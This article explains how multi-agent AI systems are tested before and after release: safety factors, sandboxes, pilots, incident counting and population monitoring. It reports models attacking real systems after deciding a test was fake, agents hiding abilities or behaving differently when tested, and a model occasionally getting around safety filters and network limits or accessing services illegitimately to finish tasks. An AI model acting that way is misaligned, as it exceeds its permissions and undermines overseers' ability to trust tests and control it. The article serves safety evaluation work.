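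In the 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety factor, as engineers do with bridges. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in the simulation, the tester expects it at rate *p* × *n* in real use, with a larger *n* for a less trustworthy simulation. A 1 percent failure rate and a factor of 5 would give 5 percent. However, the choice of *n* is largely guesswork, and if the simulation produced no failures, the formula gives zero for any *n*. Testers could avoid the zero by using the highest plausible failure rate as *p*. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is 1 percent, so a factor of 5 would again give 5 percent.

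Models may also recognize that they are in a test. They might then behave better than usual, or worse if they decide that nothing they do is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems. This problem could be worse in groups, because one agent that notices something fake can tell the rest. Testers can search the agents' messages and reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how many runs contained them. They can also make the sandbox more convincing and check whether the agents' behavior changes. If it does, the earlier results don't predict behavior in real use well. These methods don't help much with an agent that has a reason to hide an ability and never mentions it. Reid and colleagues note that a test can show that an ability exists but can't prove that it doesn't.

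Testers usually can't get copies of agents that belong to other companies, so the sequel recommends that companies in a shared market test their agents together in a common sandbox. Otherwise a company has to create stand-ins for the other companies' agents, perhaps by using more copies of its own. Copies are a weak substitute because they tend to make the same choices, while a rival's agent might do something quite different. When Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

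### Testing after release

The 2025 guide divides testing into four stages, each exposing more people to possible harm than the one before:

1. Simple simulations look for early signs of trouble.
2. A realistic sandbox tests the assembled system.
3. A small pilot puts the system to real use under close supervision.
4. Full release continues with monitoring.

Testers can use the later stages to check the earlier ones. If agents fail in 1 percent of sandbox runs and 3 percent of pilot runs, the tester can replace the guessed safety factor with a measured one of 3.

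A pilot can also mislead. Reid and colleagues warn that its extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. Its small size can hide others. The sequel gives the example of agents that shop for insurance or electricity. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents may switch to it at once. If the seller then raises its price because of the surge in demand, they may all move to the next seller, and so on. A pilot with 1 percent of customers would probably never show this, because it would have too few agents to move the price.

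After release, a company can count incidents. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the model made them to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

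A completion is a single response from the model, and a long job can take hundreds of them. If a typical job took 200, an incident rate of 0.01 percent per completion could mean an incident in up to 2 percent of jobs, so companies should report incidents per job as well. Incidents that involve a group of agents are even harder to count. The attack on Hugging Face was one event but involved about 700 agents, and publishing only one of those numbers would be misleading about the danger. The count also includes only the incidents that monitors catch.

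Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes a test against a handful of other booking agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens for the same few slots, so the result no longer applies even if nobody has changed the agent. They suggest regularly updating the simulated surroundings while also running a fixed internal test that shows whether the agent itself has changed. A company could also rerun a small set of tests whenever it changes a model, prompt or tool, and save the full set for larger changes.

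Continuous testing may suit general-purpose agents better than a single approval. Ordinary risk assessment requires a list of what a system will do, which nobody can write for an agent that might do almost anything, so many such agents never get past the trial stage. One possibility is to treat the agent more like an apprentice and let evidence of its fitness build up over time. The comparison is reasonable for how evidence is gathered, but the agent can't be held responsible for its mistakes, and a model update can replace it overnight with one that has no track record.

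### Measuring a whole population

Some groups of agents have no owner who could test them. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues warn that specialized agents could acquire a dangerous ability by working together even if none of them has crossed a danger threshold alone. According to Reid and colleagues, Tomašev's group proposes mapping which agents influence which others and looking for places in the network where abilities are concentrated. A safety policy based on evaluating one model at a time includes no such analysis.

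Even counting the members of such a population is difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for almost 90 agents. A thousand agents that recommend the same seller might represent a thousand customers or a dozen. A map of the agents' influence would need to record who controls each one, but many agents on the open internet have no verifiable identity.

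Monitoring is more practical on a platform with a single operator than on the open internet. A marketplace can track how many agents switch sellers at the same moment and pause trading when the number is too high, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. No operator can see all the agents on the open internet, and the infrastructure to monitor them doesn't exist. Companies could pool their incident reports, but they have little incentive to publish their failures. Nobody has clear authority to order a pause across several platforms.
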